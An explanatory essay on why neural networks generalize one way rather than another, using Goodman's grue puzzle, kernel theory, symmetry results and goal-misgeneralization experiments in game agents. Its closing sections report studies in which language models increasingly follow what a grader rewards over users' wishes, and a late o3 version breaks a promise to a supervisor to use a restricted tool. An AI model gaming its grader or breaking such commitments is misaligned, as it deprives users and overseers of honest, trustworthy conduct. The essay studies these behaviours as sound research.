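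Hubinger's reply to the parody depended on parameter volume. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured it for a small network that takes seven bits as input and outputs one. Seven bits make 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They chose the network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time.

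This link from weights to functions is called the *parameter-function map*, and it is extremely uneven. In 100 million draws, simple functions turned up repeatedly, whereas if all functions took up equal volumes of weight space, almost certainly no function would have appeared twice. The researchers measured a function's complexity K by how far a compression method can shorten its list of outputs, and found that the function's probability falls roughly as 2^(−K). Each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the probability, as in Solomonoff's prior, though here nobody deliberately built in the preference for simplicity.

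Each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability but doubles the number of functions. These effects cancel, so a random network is about as likely to have one level of complexity as another. Drawing the weights from a distribution eight times as wide weakens the bias towards simple functions. The simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but complex functions are so numerous that most random networks compute one of them.

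Training on 64 of the 128 inputs leaves 2⁶⁴ functions with zero training loss, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. When its starting weights were drawn from a narrow distribution, the network did well on those inputs if the target function was simple. With a wide distribution it did much worse, and on very complex targets both versions failed.

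Zero loss rules out the functions that get a training case wrong and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, just as early green emeralds leave the gemologist's odds unchanged. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that lower the loss, fits this picture fairly well, since it arrives at each function about as often as random weights that fit the data would. The match is not exact, and Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the training method adds. They also trained from 1,000 sets of starting weights for each target and got many different functions, so the random seed matters too.

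Simplicity here also depends on the encoding. Suppose one of the seven bits gives a gem's colour (1 for green) and another gives the time (0 during training, 1 afterwards). If the 128 inputs are listed with the colour bit changing slowest and the time bit next, the rule "output 1 for green gems" is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, while "output 1 for grue gems" is 32 zeros, 64 ones and 32 zeros. If the engineers replace the colour bit with one that is 1 for grue gems, the two lists swap. The probabilities that random weights produce each rule also swap, because the probability of the rule "copy this bit" doesn't depend on what the bit stands for.

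Mingard and colleagues suggest that networks succeed on so many scientific problems because the networks' bias matches something deep in the structure of nature. If they are right, we have a reason to trust the bias. But scientists trained those networks on inputs encoded in ordinary physical terms, so the successes are evidence for the bias combined with that encoding, not for the bias alone.

### A kernel with two inputs

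In one simplified case, the effect of a bias is easy to work out exactly. As a network's layers get wider, its training comes to resemble *kernel regression*, a method that predicts the label of a new case by comparing it with the training cases. The kernel K(x, x′) is a number that measures how alike two inputs are. For an extremely wide network, the architecture determines it. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, use the fact that every such kernel amounts to a list of functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, with a weight λ for each:

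K(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

Take a world with two emeralds, one that somebody examines before t and one that somebody examines after. Code green as +1 and blue as −1. Two functions are enough to describe every possibility:

- The constant function is +1 on both emeralds, so it says that both are green.
- The sign-changing function is +1 before and −1 after, so it says that both are grue.

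The only training case is the early emerald, which is green. With a single training case, the method predicts for any input x

prediction(x) = K(x, before) / K(before, before)

Suppose the constant function has weight 1 and the sign-changing one has weight 0.01. Then K(before, before) = 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. The sign-changing function contributes negatively for the late emerald, so K(after, before) = 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The prediction is therefore 0.99/1.01, or about +0.98, which corresponds to green.

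| Weight on "both green" | Weight on "both grue" | Prediction for the early emerald | Prediction for the late emerald |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | +1 | +0.98 |
| 0.01 | 1 | +1 | −0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

Swapping the weights gives a learner that is just as confident that the other emerald is blue. Training loss is zero in every row because all three learners predict the colour of the observed emerald exactly. With equal weights, the learner gives green and blue equal probability for the other emerald, as it does with the uniform prior over colour sequences.

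The formula contains no random numbers, so in this limit the learner gives the same answer whatever the seed. The only remaining question is where the weights come from.

### Favouring green costs grue

Simon and colleagues measure how well a kernel can learn a function by the function's *learnability*. They train the kernel on cases labeled by the function, then average the product of the true value and the kernel's prediction over all inputs. For a function whose only values are +1 and −1, perfect learning gives a learnability of 1.

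In the first row of the table, a learner trained in the green world predicts +1 and +0.98 where the truth is +1 and +1, so the average product of prediction and truth is 0.99. In the grue world it makes the same predictions, but the truth about the late emerald is −1, so the products are +1 and −0.98 and their average is 0.01. The two learnabilities add up to 1, which is the number of training cases.

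Simon and colleagues prove that this always happens whenever the learner fits its training data exactly. For any complete set of orthogonal functions (enough functions to build every other, none overlapping with the rest), the learnabilities then add up to exactly n, the number of training cases. Adding a penalty that prevents an exact fit makes the total smaller. A kernel can therefore become better at learning green only by becoming worse at learning something else, here grue.

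The conservation law is related to the no-free-lunch theorem but sharper. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible labelling, and ten inputs can be given two labels in 1,024 ways, while the conservation law sums over only ten functions. Simon and colleagues checked it on ten points around a circle, where the learnabilities added up to n exactly for kernels and approximately for wide neural networks.

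Seeing data can make a learner with the wrong bias less accurate. Before it sees any emerald, the learner in the example predicts 0 for both, and its average squared error is 1. If the world is grue, seeing one green emerald raises the error to about 1.96, because the learner now confidently predicts that the late one is green too. Simon and colleagues show that the error rises whenever the true function's weight is small enough compared with the other functions' weights.

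### Rotating the inputs makes no difference

In practice, engineers choose an architecture, which determines the weights on different functions. We can learn a lot about those weights from symmetry, without calculating them.

Suppose one engineer describes each gem to a network by its redness r and greenness g, while another uses overall brightness, (r + g)/√2, and the balance between the colours, (g − r)/√2. Plotted on a graph, the second description is the first rotated by 45 degrees. The choice doesn't matter for an ordinary *fully connected* network, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) calls a learning method rotationally invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the test input together leaves its prediction unchanged or, for a method with a random element, leaves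 the distribution of its predictions unchanged. Ng's examples include networks trained in the standard way, as long as their starting weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, such as a Gaussian (bell curve) for each weight.

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, explain the difference by imagining two people who train networks on the same problem in different coordinates. A unit in the first layer responds only to a weighted sum of the inputs, and rotating the inputs and the weights together leaves this sum unchanged. Each gradient descent step then moves the rotated weights in the correspondingly rotated direction, so the two networks keep matching throughout training. The starting weights also match, at least on average over seeds, because a Gaussian makes every orientation equally likely.

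The symmetry belongs to the training procedure. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) point out in *On the non-universality of deep learning* that a trained network will usually respond differently if its input is rotated. Only retraining on rotated data restores the original predictions.

This result partly resolves the worry about encodings. An infinite family of encodings, all related by rotation, leads to the same generalizations, so nobody has to justify choosing one of them over the others.

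### Grue is not a rotation

Unfortunately the change from green to grue lies outside that family. Let c be a gem's colour, +1 for green and −1 for blue, and let t be +1 during training and −1 afterwards. Then g = c × t is +1 for a grue gem and −1 for a bleen one. The robot's four kinds of gem look like this in the two encodings:

| Gem | Encoding (c, t) | Encoding (g, t) |
|---|---|---|
| Green, during training | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) |
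| Blue, during training | (−1, +1) | (−1, +1) |
| Green, later | (+1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Blue, later | (−1, −1) | (+1, −1) |

The new encoding leaves both kinds of training gem where they were and swaps the positions of the two later kinds. No rotation about the origin can do that, because one that keeps both training points in place keeps every point in place. The swap also changes which gems are close together. An early green gem and a late green gem differ in one number when described by c and t, but in both when described by g and t. These different distances correspond to the grue speaker's different sense of "same".

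Simon and colleagues describe what a rotation-invariant kernel does with inputs that are all +1 or −1. Its functions are products of input bits, and the weight on each product depends only on how many bits it contains. Two bits give four functions: the constant, c, t and c × t. Suppose the robot outputs +1 to fetch a gem and −1 to leave it. The green goal is then to output c, a single bit, and the grue goal is to output c × t, a product of two. Call their weights λ₁ and λ₂. After training on one green gem to fetch and one blue gem to leave, the prediction for a later green gem works out as

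(λ₁ − λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

With weights of 1 and 0.01, the output is again +0.98, so the robot fetches the green gem. If the engineers use g and t instead, a single bit represents the grue goal. A later green gem is then encoded as (−1, −1) and the output is −0.98, so the robot leaves it and fetches the blue one.

No change of architecture or training method would remove this flip. During training t is always +1, so c and g are the same number, and the two encodings produce identical training data. With the same seed, the two networks end up with identical weights. They pursue different goals only because their sensors later deliver different numbers.

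The weights in this example are convenient round numbers, and a real architecture may have a much weaker preference. Theorists have proved that the weights of fully connected kernels fall as products get longer, but the proof only compares odd lengths with odd lengths and even lengths with even lengths. They have no general proof that a single bit has a larger weight than a product of two bits. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, no constant terms, and units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the standard formula gives a λ₁ about 1.47 times λ₂. The prediction for a later green gem is then only +0.19.

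#### Why a learner can't be neutral

A learner that treats (c, t) and (g, t) alike, as gradient descent treats rotated inputs alike, has no preference between green and grue, and so cannot apply what it learns about colour in training to later gems. This follows from Abbe and Boix-Adserà's definition of symmetry. The change of encoding leaves every training gem as it was, so the training data stay the same. If the change makes no difference to the learner, its response to a later green gem must have the same distribution as its response to a later blue one. Over many seeds, it would fetch the two equally often.

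Any system that generalizes about colour must treat green and grue differently, so this asymmetry is not a defect in networks. The question is whether the asymmetry in a particular system has a good cause. For the robot, the cause could be its camera, which would need an added clock to deliver g instead of c. Norton and Scorzato make this point about instruments, and it fits networks better than speakers because a network's encoding comes from actual hardware. Given a camera, a preference for rules that use few inputs favours the green goal for a non-arbitrary reason, but only over goals like grue, which need an added switch.

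### Colour against position

The left-wall goal needs no switch. Let p be +1 for a gem by the left wall and −1 for a gem by the right wall, and suppose that the green gem was on the left and the blue gem on the right in every training episode. Then c and p are equal throughout training. "Output c" and "output p" both have zero loss, and each uses one bit.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà's results show that the order of the inputs does not matter for a fully connected network whose starting weights are independent draws from one distribution. Swapping c and p therefore has no effect on training, and because the two are equal in every training case, it does not change the data either. So, over random seeds, the network learns the colour rule exactly as often as the position rule. Kernel regression, which has no seed, predicts exactly 0 for a green gem by the right wall.

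Real inputs are rarely so evenly matched. Suppose the engineers feed in three copies of the colour bit and one of the position bit, and the learner simply outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. The kernel is then 3cc′ + pp′, and the prediction for a green gem by the right wall is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = +0.5. Colour now determines the sign of the prediction, though the learner has received no new information about the gems. With three copies of the position bit and one of the colour bit, position would determine the sign instead.

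Something similar might happen if a gem filled more of the picture, since more pixels would carry its colour. That has no bearing on which goal the designers intended, though one could call it a fact about the world.

### Architectures and optimizers with preferred axes

Many of the networks people use are not rotationally invariant, which can be an advantage because rotationally invariant methods can need many more training cases. Ng considers inputs with n features, only one of which matters. A rotationally invariant method can need a number of training cases that grows at least in proportion to n, because it treats every direction in the space of inputs as a possible answer. Logistic regression, a simple method for predicting yes or no, can need only a number that grows like the logarithm of n if it is trained with a penalty on the total size of its weights. In Ng's experiments with 100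 training cases, this version had low error even with 1,000 features, while a rotationally invariant version did little better than guessing.

Image networks break the symmetry by convolution, applying the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. This builds in a particular grid of pixels and the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Li and colleagues prove that on some tasks the number of training cases a fully connected network needs grows with the square of the input size, while a convolutional network needs only a fixed number. When they trained both kinds to detect whether a picture's first colour channel was stronger than its second, the convolutional networks consistently did better, on random noise as well as on photographs. In this case the built-in assumption matches how pictures work, so engineers can defend it without appealing to habit.

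Symmetry also makes some gruesome rules infeasible to learn. Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that fully connected networks trained by gradient descent with a little random noise can't learn, in any reasonable time, a rule that multiplies together half the input bits. Training doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so a network that could learn one such product could learn them all. For 100 bits there are about 10²⁹ of these products, and no single function resembles more than a few of them. Simon and colleagues have a similar result for the product of all d bits when d is odd. With 21 bits, a rotation-invariant kernel needs at least 524,288 training cases, a quarter of all possible inputs, to get its squared error below 0.25.

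These proofs rule out a goal that reverses under some very complicated condition, but not the grue goal, which multiplies only two bits. They also don't rule out a goal that reverses under a complicated condition if another input already indicates when that condition holds, such as a warning light that comes on exactly then.

#### Adam

The *optimizer* is the rule that turns slopes of the loss into changes in the weights, and it can also have preferred axes. Adam, one of the most popular, scales the step for each weight separately. Li and colleagues list the changes of encoding that leave training of a fully connected network unaffected:

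| Change to the inputs | Optimizers that it does not affect | Starting weights it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering them | Gradient descent, Adam, AdaGrad | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Reversing some of their signs | Gradient descent, Adam, AdaGrad | Equally likely to be positive or negative |
| Rotating them | Gradient descent | Independent Gaussian draws |
| Any invertible linear map | Newton's method | All zero |

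The last row covers the most encodings, but even there the change from colour to grueness is missing, because it is not linear.

DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, show how much the axes can matter. Their data are points on a plane. One class forms two clusters, the other forms a single cluster to one side, and the best boundary between them is bent. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while Adam learns a bent one close to the best. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) had already found this difference and concluded that Adam learns richer features. It also reported that Adam outperformed gradient descent on six standard data sets with misleading features.

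DePavia and colleagues then rotated the same points by π/32 radians, less than six degrees. Gradient descent again learned a straight boundary, rotated along with the data. Adam now also learned a straight boundary, but a worse one than gradient descent's. Their proof covers a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the slope, but their experiments with Adam itself gave the same result.

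Both encodings in this example are ordinary, unlike grue, and hold the same information, yet one of the most widely used training methods learns different rules from them. A goal learned from only one of the encodings would be hard to describe as the one the training cases support.

### Finding the axes in the data

DePavia and colleagues propose a remedy that chooses the axes from the data. They measure the slopes of the loss at many random weight settings, find the main directions in which those slopes point, and run Adam along these directions instead of the original ones. Rotating the data rotates these directions too, so Adam still learns the bent boundary. But the method can't separate colour from grueness, because it works from the training numbers, which are the same in both encodings.

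A network might do better with unlabelled pictures of gems from many periods, much as Garrabrant's method needs gems from both sides of t. Many researchers hoped that a network could find the separate factors behind such pictures, such as shape, colour and position, by looking for features that vary independently. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this is impossible without further assumptions. If the data come from two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many other sets of independent factors generate exactly the same data. In some of these sets, every new factor depends on every old one.

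A grue-like example shows how an alternative factor can arise. Suppose that hue is independent of time and that each gem has a hue rank from 0 to 1, with every rank equally common. A quantity that equals a gem's rank before t and 1 minus its rank afterwards is also spread evenly from 0 to 1 and independent of time. Garrabrant's method relies on the statistical trace left by an uneven split between green and blue. With a continuous range of hues, there is always a reversed version that leaves no such trace.

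Locatello and colleagues conclude that a learner needs both inductive biases that favour some factors and data in which those factors are the real ones. They tested six methods on seven sets of pictures with known factors, training more than 12,000 networks. Random seeds and tuning mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to recognize the good networks without using labels. So the biases that existing methods add do not consistently pick out the factors people have in mind.

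### Representations fixed up to a linear map

Labels help considerably. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) study networks that turn an input x into a list of M numbers, the representation f(x), and give each possible answer y its own list g(y). The probability of an answer depends on f(x)·g(y), the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. Many image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, where the answer is the next piece of text.

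Roeder and colleagues prove that if two such networks give the same probabilities for every input and answer in the data, and the answers are varied enough, then each network's representation is an invertible linear map of the other's. For two answers A and B, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (g(A) − g(B))·f(x), which is the same number for both networks. M pairs of answers whose differences g(A) − g(B) are linearly independent give M linear equations, which we can solve for one network's f(x) in terms of the other's.

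This is an advance on Goodman's symmetry, because a linear map can't turn colour into grueness. If a weighted sum of one network's features gives a gem's colour, then some weighted sum of the other's does too. But grueness, c × t, is not a weighted sum of c and t, even with a constant added. The gems (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) would require the constant to be +1, and the other two would require it to be −1. So if one network represents only a gem's colour and the time, any network with a representation of the same size that makes the same predictions in both periods must also represent colour linearly, and cannot represent grueness that way. The predictions therefore determine whether green or grue is easier to read off, whatever vocabulary we use.

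The theorem does not determine which basis a network uses for its representations. Adding some features to others and rescaling them changes none of the network's predictions if the answer lists change to match. A network may therefore represent colour as one feature or spread it across hundreds. This matters for explaining a network's goal by the features it happens to have, because a rule that uses one feature in one basis may use many in another.

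The condition on variety also requires more than M possible answers. A language model that chooses among 50,000 pieces of text can meet it with a representation of 1,000 numbers (M = 1,000). A robot that can only fetch or leave a gem meets it only if M is 1, so its training would determine very little about how it represents the room.

Even for a language model, the result assumes that the two networks already make the same predictions. Two real training runs agree only approximately, and whether their representations match closely enough to matter has to be measured. The equations also hold only for inputs that have some probability of appearing in the data. If all of those inputs come from before t, two networks can make identical predictions on them and have matching representations of every gem they were trained on, while no linear map relates their representations of later gems.

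## Experiments on agents whose rewards fit more than one goal

Researchers have put real networks in the position of the imaginary robot with the gems. They train an agent in a simple video game where two goals earn the same reward, then change the game so that the two goals require different moves. The agent's choice reflects its inductive bias, since its training rewards fit both goals equally well.

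### A coin that never moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first demonstrations. One agent was trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. In the training levels the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The agent learned to go where the coin had always been.

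The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the monsters and reached the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin. They had kept their skills, since otherwise they would have died on the way or got stuck, but they used them for a proxy goal. This happened with several different random seeds. Like the left-wall goal, "go right" was a definite and repeatable outcome that the designers did not want.

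A program generated the levels, so their layouts varied a great deal, but this variety did not help because the coin's position never changed. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels largely fixed the problem, and moving it in more levels helped further.

In another game, a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner. Going to the corner then failed in some training mazes, but the agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large. So an agent can keep following a proxy even when doing so loses it some reward in training.

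A proxy can also be a step toward the intended goal. In a game with keys and chests, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

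#### Two proxies in one agent

The agents in these games have an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, so one might expect both to learn the same goal.

In CoinRun, the actor and critic learned different goals. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates of future reward were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The critic had learned something like "reach the wall", and the actor had learned "go right". Both rules fit every training level,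 and both came from the same training run.

### Yellow gem or red line

In the coin and cheese games, the two possible goals are a place and an object. To compare two visual features, color and shape, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random spot in a maze. In the test mazes, they replaced it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where they had to cross the red line to reach it. A natural explanation is that the agents had learned to go to yellow things.

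Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes. They found that the original test was flawed because the game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the red line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so in many of the tests the agent could not have seen the line.

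They rebuilt the game with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that stayed pure when the image was shrunk. Their first agent also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which also determined the training levels, and tested each one on the same 1,000 levels.

A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, while one moving at random needed about 96, so the researchers could tell a change of goal from a loss of skill. Because an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

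Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. With a green line in place of the red one, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. If the agents had learned "go to yellow things", changing the line's color should have made no difference.

#### What the agents had learned to look for

The agents receive each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. None of the grids is for yellow. A pure yellow pixel has the highest possible value for red and green and zero for blue, so an agent can find a yellow line with the red grid alone or the green grid alone. On a black background, the objects look like this:

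| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. When offered a green line and the gem, it sees both and should choose the line, which has the shape it met in training. An agent that relies on the red channel should do the reverse, choosing the gem over a green line.

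Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this is mostly what happened. In Goodman's terms, many of the agents had projected "bright in the green channel" or "bright in the red channel" rather than "yellow" or "line". The first predicate is true of green, yellow, white and turquoise things, a class for which English has no word.

They tested the explanation by training 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds instead of the game's textured ones, whose colours are spread unevenly over the three channels. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. When the agents chose between a red line and a green one, roughly as many preferred red as green. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

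The proofs about symmetry lead us to expect something like this. A yellow pixel has equal red and green values, so it changes a unit's red and green weights by the same amount at each training step. Yellow pixels alone would therefore leave the difference between the two weights at its random initial value. Other objects can change that difference, and the researchers suggest that the colours of the walls or the mouse explain why agents that preferred the red line lost some skill while those that preferred the green line did not.

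The encoding therefore explains why agents learned a channel instead of yellow, since their input consists of color channels. It doesn't explain why an agent preferred red to green or green to red, which depended on the random seed.

#### What the channels do not explain

If agents differ mainly in the channel they rely on, the agents that most strongly prefer a green line to a red one should also most strongly prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In a regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape as well as colour.

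In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Such a line appears in only one colour channel, so they expected every agent to learn the same goal. They then gave the agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in the red channel. About half went for the line and half for the gem. The researchers say they cannot explain the split.

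Perhaps the first group had learned the shape and the second had learned to avoid anything that shows up in the green channel. The second guess has a little support, since the same agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that the agents may have treated the other lines as walls.

Finally, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three channels, and had each agent choose between two objects in 11 pairings. Only one was highly skilled and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Two others had no preference between a white line and a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

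A strong preference over 1,000 levels is not noise, although sorting 512 agents by 22 measurements will turn up some extremes, and the researchers dismiss one of their own examples as a statistical accident. If one seed in 500 gives an unusual goal, a laboratory that trains ten copies has about a 98% chance of never seeing it. Few developers could afford to train even ten copies of a large model.

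### What the remedies add

Each successful remedy for these failures adds information that the original training levels lacked. The simplest is to place the coin at random in 2% of levels, where an agent that goes right earns less than one that gets the coin.

#### One choice by a person

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, use much less information. Their algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is proprietary, but they describe its steps. An agent trains on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, recording what it sees but getting no rewards. ACE compares the new pictures with the old ones and produces two guesses about what the reward was for. In CoinRun, the guesses were reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

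The algorithm then shows a person a picture that illustrates each guess, and the person picks one. This choice is a single bit of information. The agent trains a little longer in the new levels, scoring itself with the chosen guess. A "prudent" version does without the person and pursues the average of the two guesses. The researchers tested all the agents on levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
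|---|---|
| Simple program that always heads right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person's choice | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin only because it lies on the way. The standard agent did only slightly better, probably because it had learned to avoid monsters. The new pictures added about 6 percentage points, and the person's choice added about 6 more. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the scores do not show whether it ignored the coin or died on the way.

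The unlabelled pictures show that the coin is not always at the right-hand end, just as gems from both periods show that a green gem need not be grue. The person then decides whether the goal is the coin or the right-hand end. This works only if the intended goal is one of the two guesses. Many reward functions fit the training levels but differ on the new ones, and the algorithm's bias determines which two the person sees.

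#### Searching for levels where the agent does badly

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study training in which levels that separate two goals are present but rare. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the mazes, and an agent can earn at most 1 per maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Standard training maximises the average reward, but never perfectly, so it may leave this behaviour uncorrected. The researchers prove that if the share of separating levels is no larger than training's shortfall from the best possible average, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can count as fully trained.

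Their alternative uses *regret*, which is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. The adversary therefore keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

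In the ideal version, the agent minimizes its maximum regret over all mixtures of levels, hence the name *minimax* regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within some margin of this ideal is within the same margin of the best possible reward on any mixture of levels the training environment can produce. The result covers strange goals as well as ordinary proxies. An agent that went for the cheese except when a warning light was on would have high regret in levels with the light on, so a perfect adversary would find those levels, provided the simulator had a warning light.

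They compared standard training with several regret-based methods in three maze games, varying the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10:

- Standard training went wrong in two games until about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the third game 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore no general recipe.
- In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels separated the goals.
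- The strongest method used a program that calculated the best possible reward in each level exactly. It worked in all three games at every share above zero.
- Methods that had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own record did worse. In the game with keys and chests, one did worse than standard training, because agents rarely stumbled on a high score and the estimates misled the adversary.

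Minimax regret makes good use of evidence about the intended goal, but the levels and rewards must provide that evidence. If there are no separating levels, a method that only replays levels cannot find any, though an adversary that edits levels can still succeed if its edits happen to create some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the separating levels. This is a demanding assumption, because designers who did not think of a situation may not have written a sensible reward for it.

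### When the proxy is the grader

Developers train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing code, where an automated *grader* scores the result. In every such task, a model could learn the proxy goal of doing whatever the grader rewards. Wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, this model would behave identically to one that does what its developers intend.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes the grader rewards and measuring how its behaviour changes. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on this belief. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

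A prompt that stated the grader's preference might look like a test, and a capable model might do what it thought the testers wanted. So the researchers taught the model about the preferences by training it on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

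The documents need to include an opposing party because, in early trials, they described only one party's preference and models inferred that others shared it. A model might therefore have written comprehensions to please its users even if the documents described another party. To check the improved method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please.

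They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership. Preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set other parties against each other.

Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish its task without it. In one set of documents the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. The table gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

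| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. Both sets of documents drew attention to honesty in general and made the early version break fewer promises than before, so the gap between the columns is more informative than the separate figures.

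*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's post on OpenAI's blog, adds a check on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in their scoring. In the coding-style test, this training raised the gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b. The other model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, consistent with Redwood's impression that it had learned to exploit scoring flaws less strongly.

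The o3 result may not hold for other models. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reports trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and not finding the effect. Two models are too few to show whether the results differ because of the amount of training, the kind of task or something else.

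### Why variety can favour seeking reward

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

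Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a model trains for 40 steps, and each step doubles the strength of every strategy that would have earned the reward. In any one environment, a local rule such as "run to the right" starts out about a million (2²⁰) times as strong as the general strategy "work out what earns reward here, and do it". Consider two ways to spend the 40 steps:

- With one environment, both strategies double at every step, so the local rule keeps its lead of a million to one.
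- With four environments and ten steps in each, each local rule grows by a factor of 2¹⁰. The general strategy works in all four, so it grows by 2⁴⁰ and ends up about 1,000 times as strong as any of the local rules.

Every strategy in this example earns full reward wherever it applies, so training loss does not distinguish them. The general strategy prevails because it replaces four rules with one, so it is simpler in a sense. Real training is messier because it mostly strengthens strategies that the model already uses occasionally. *Physics of RL* describes another toy model with a similar outcome, in which enough variety in training makes reasoning about reward dominate, however unlikely that reasoning is at first.

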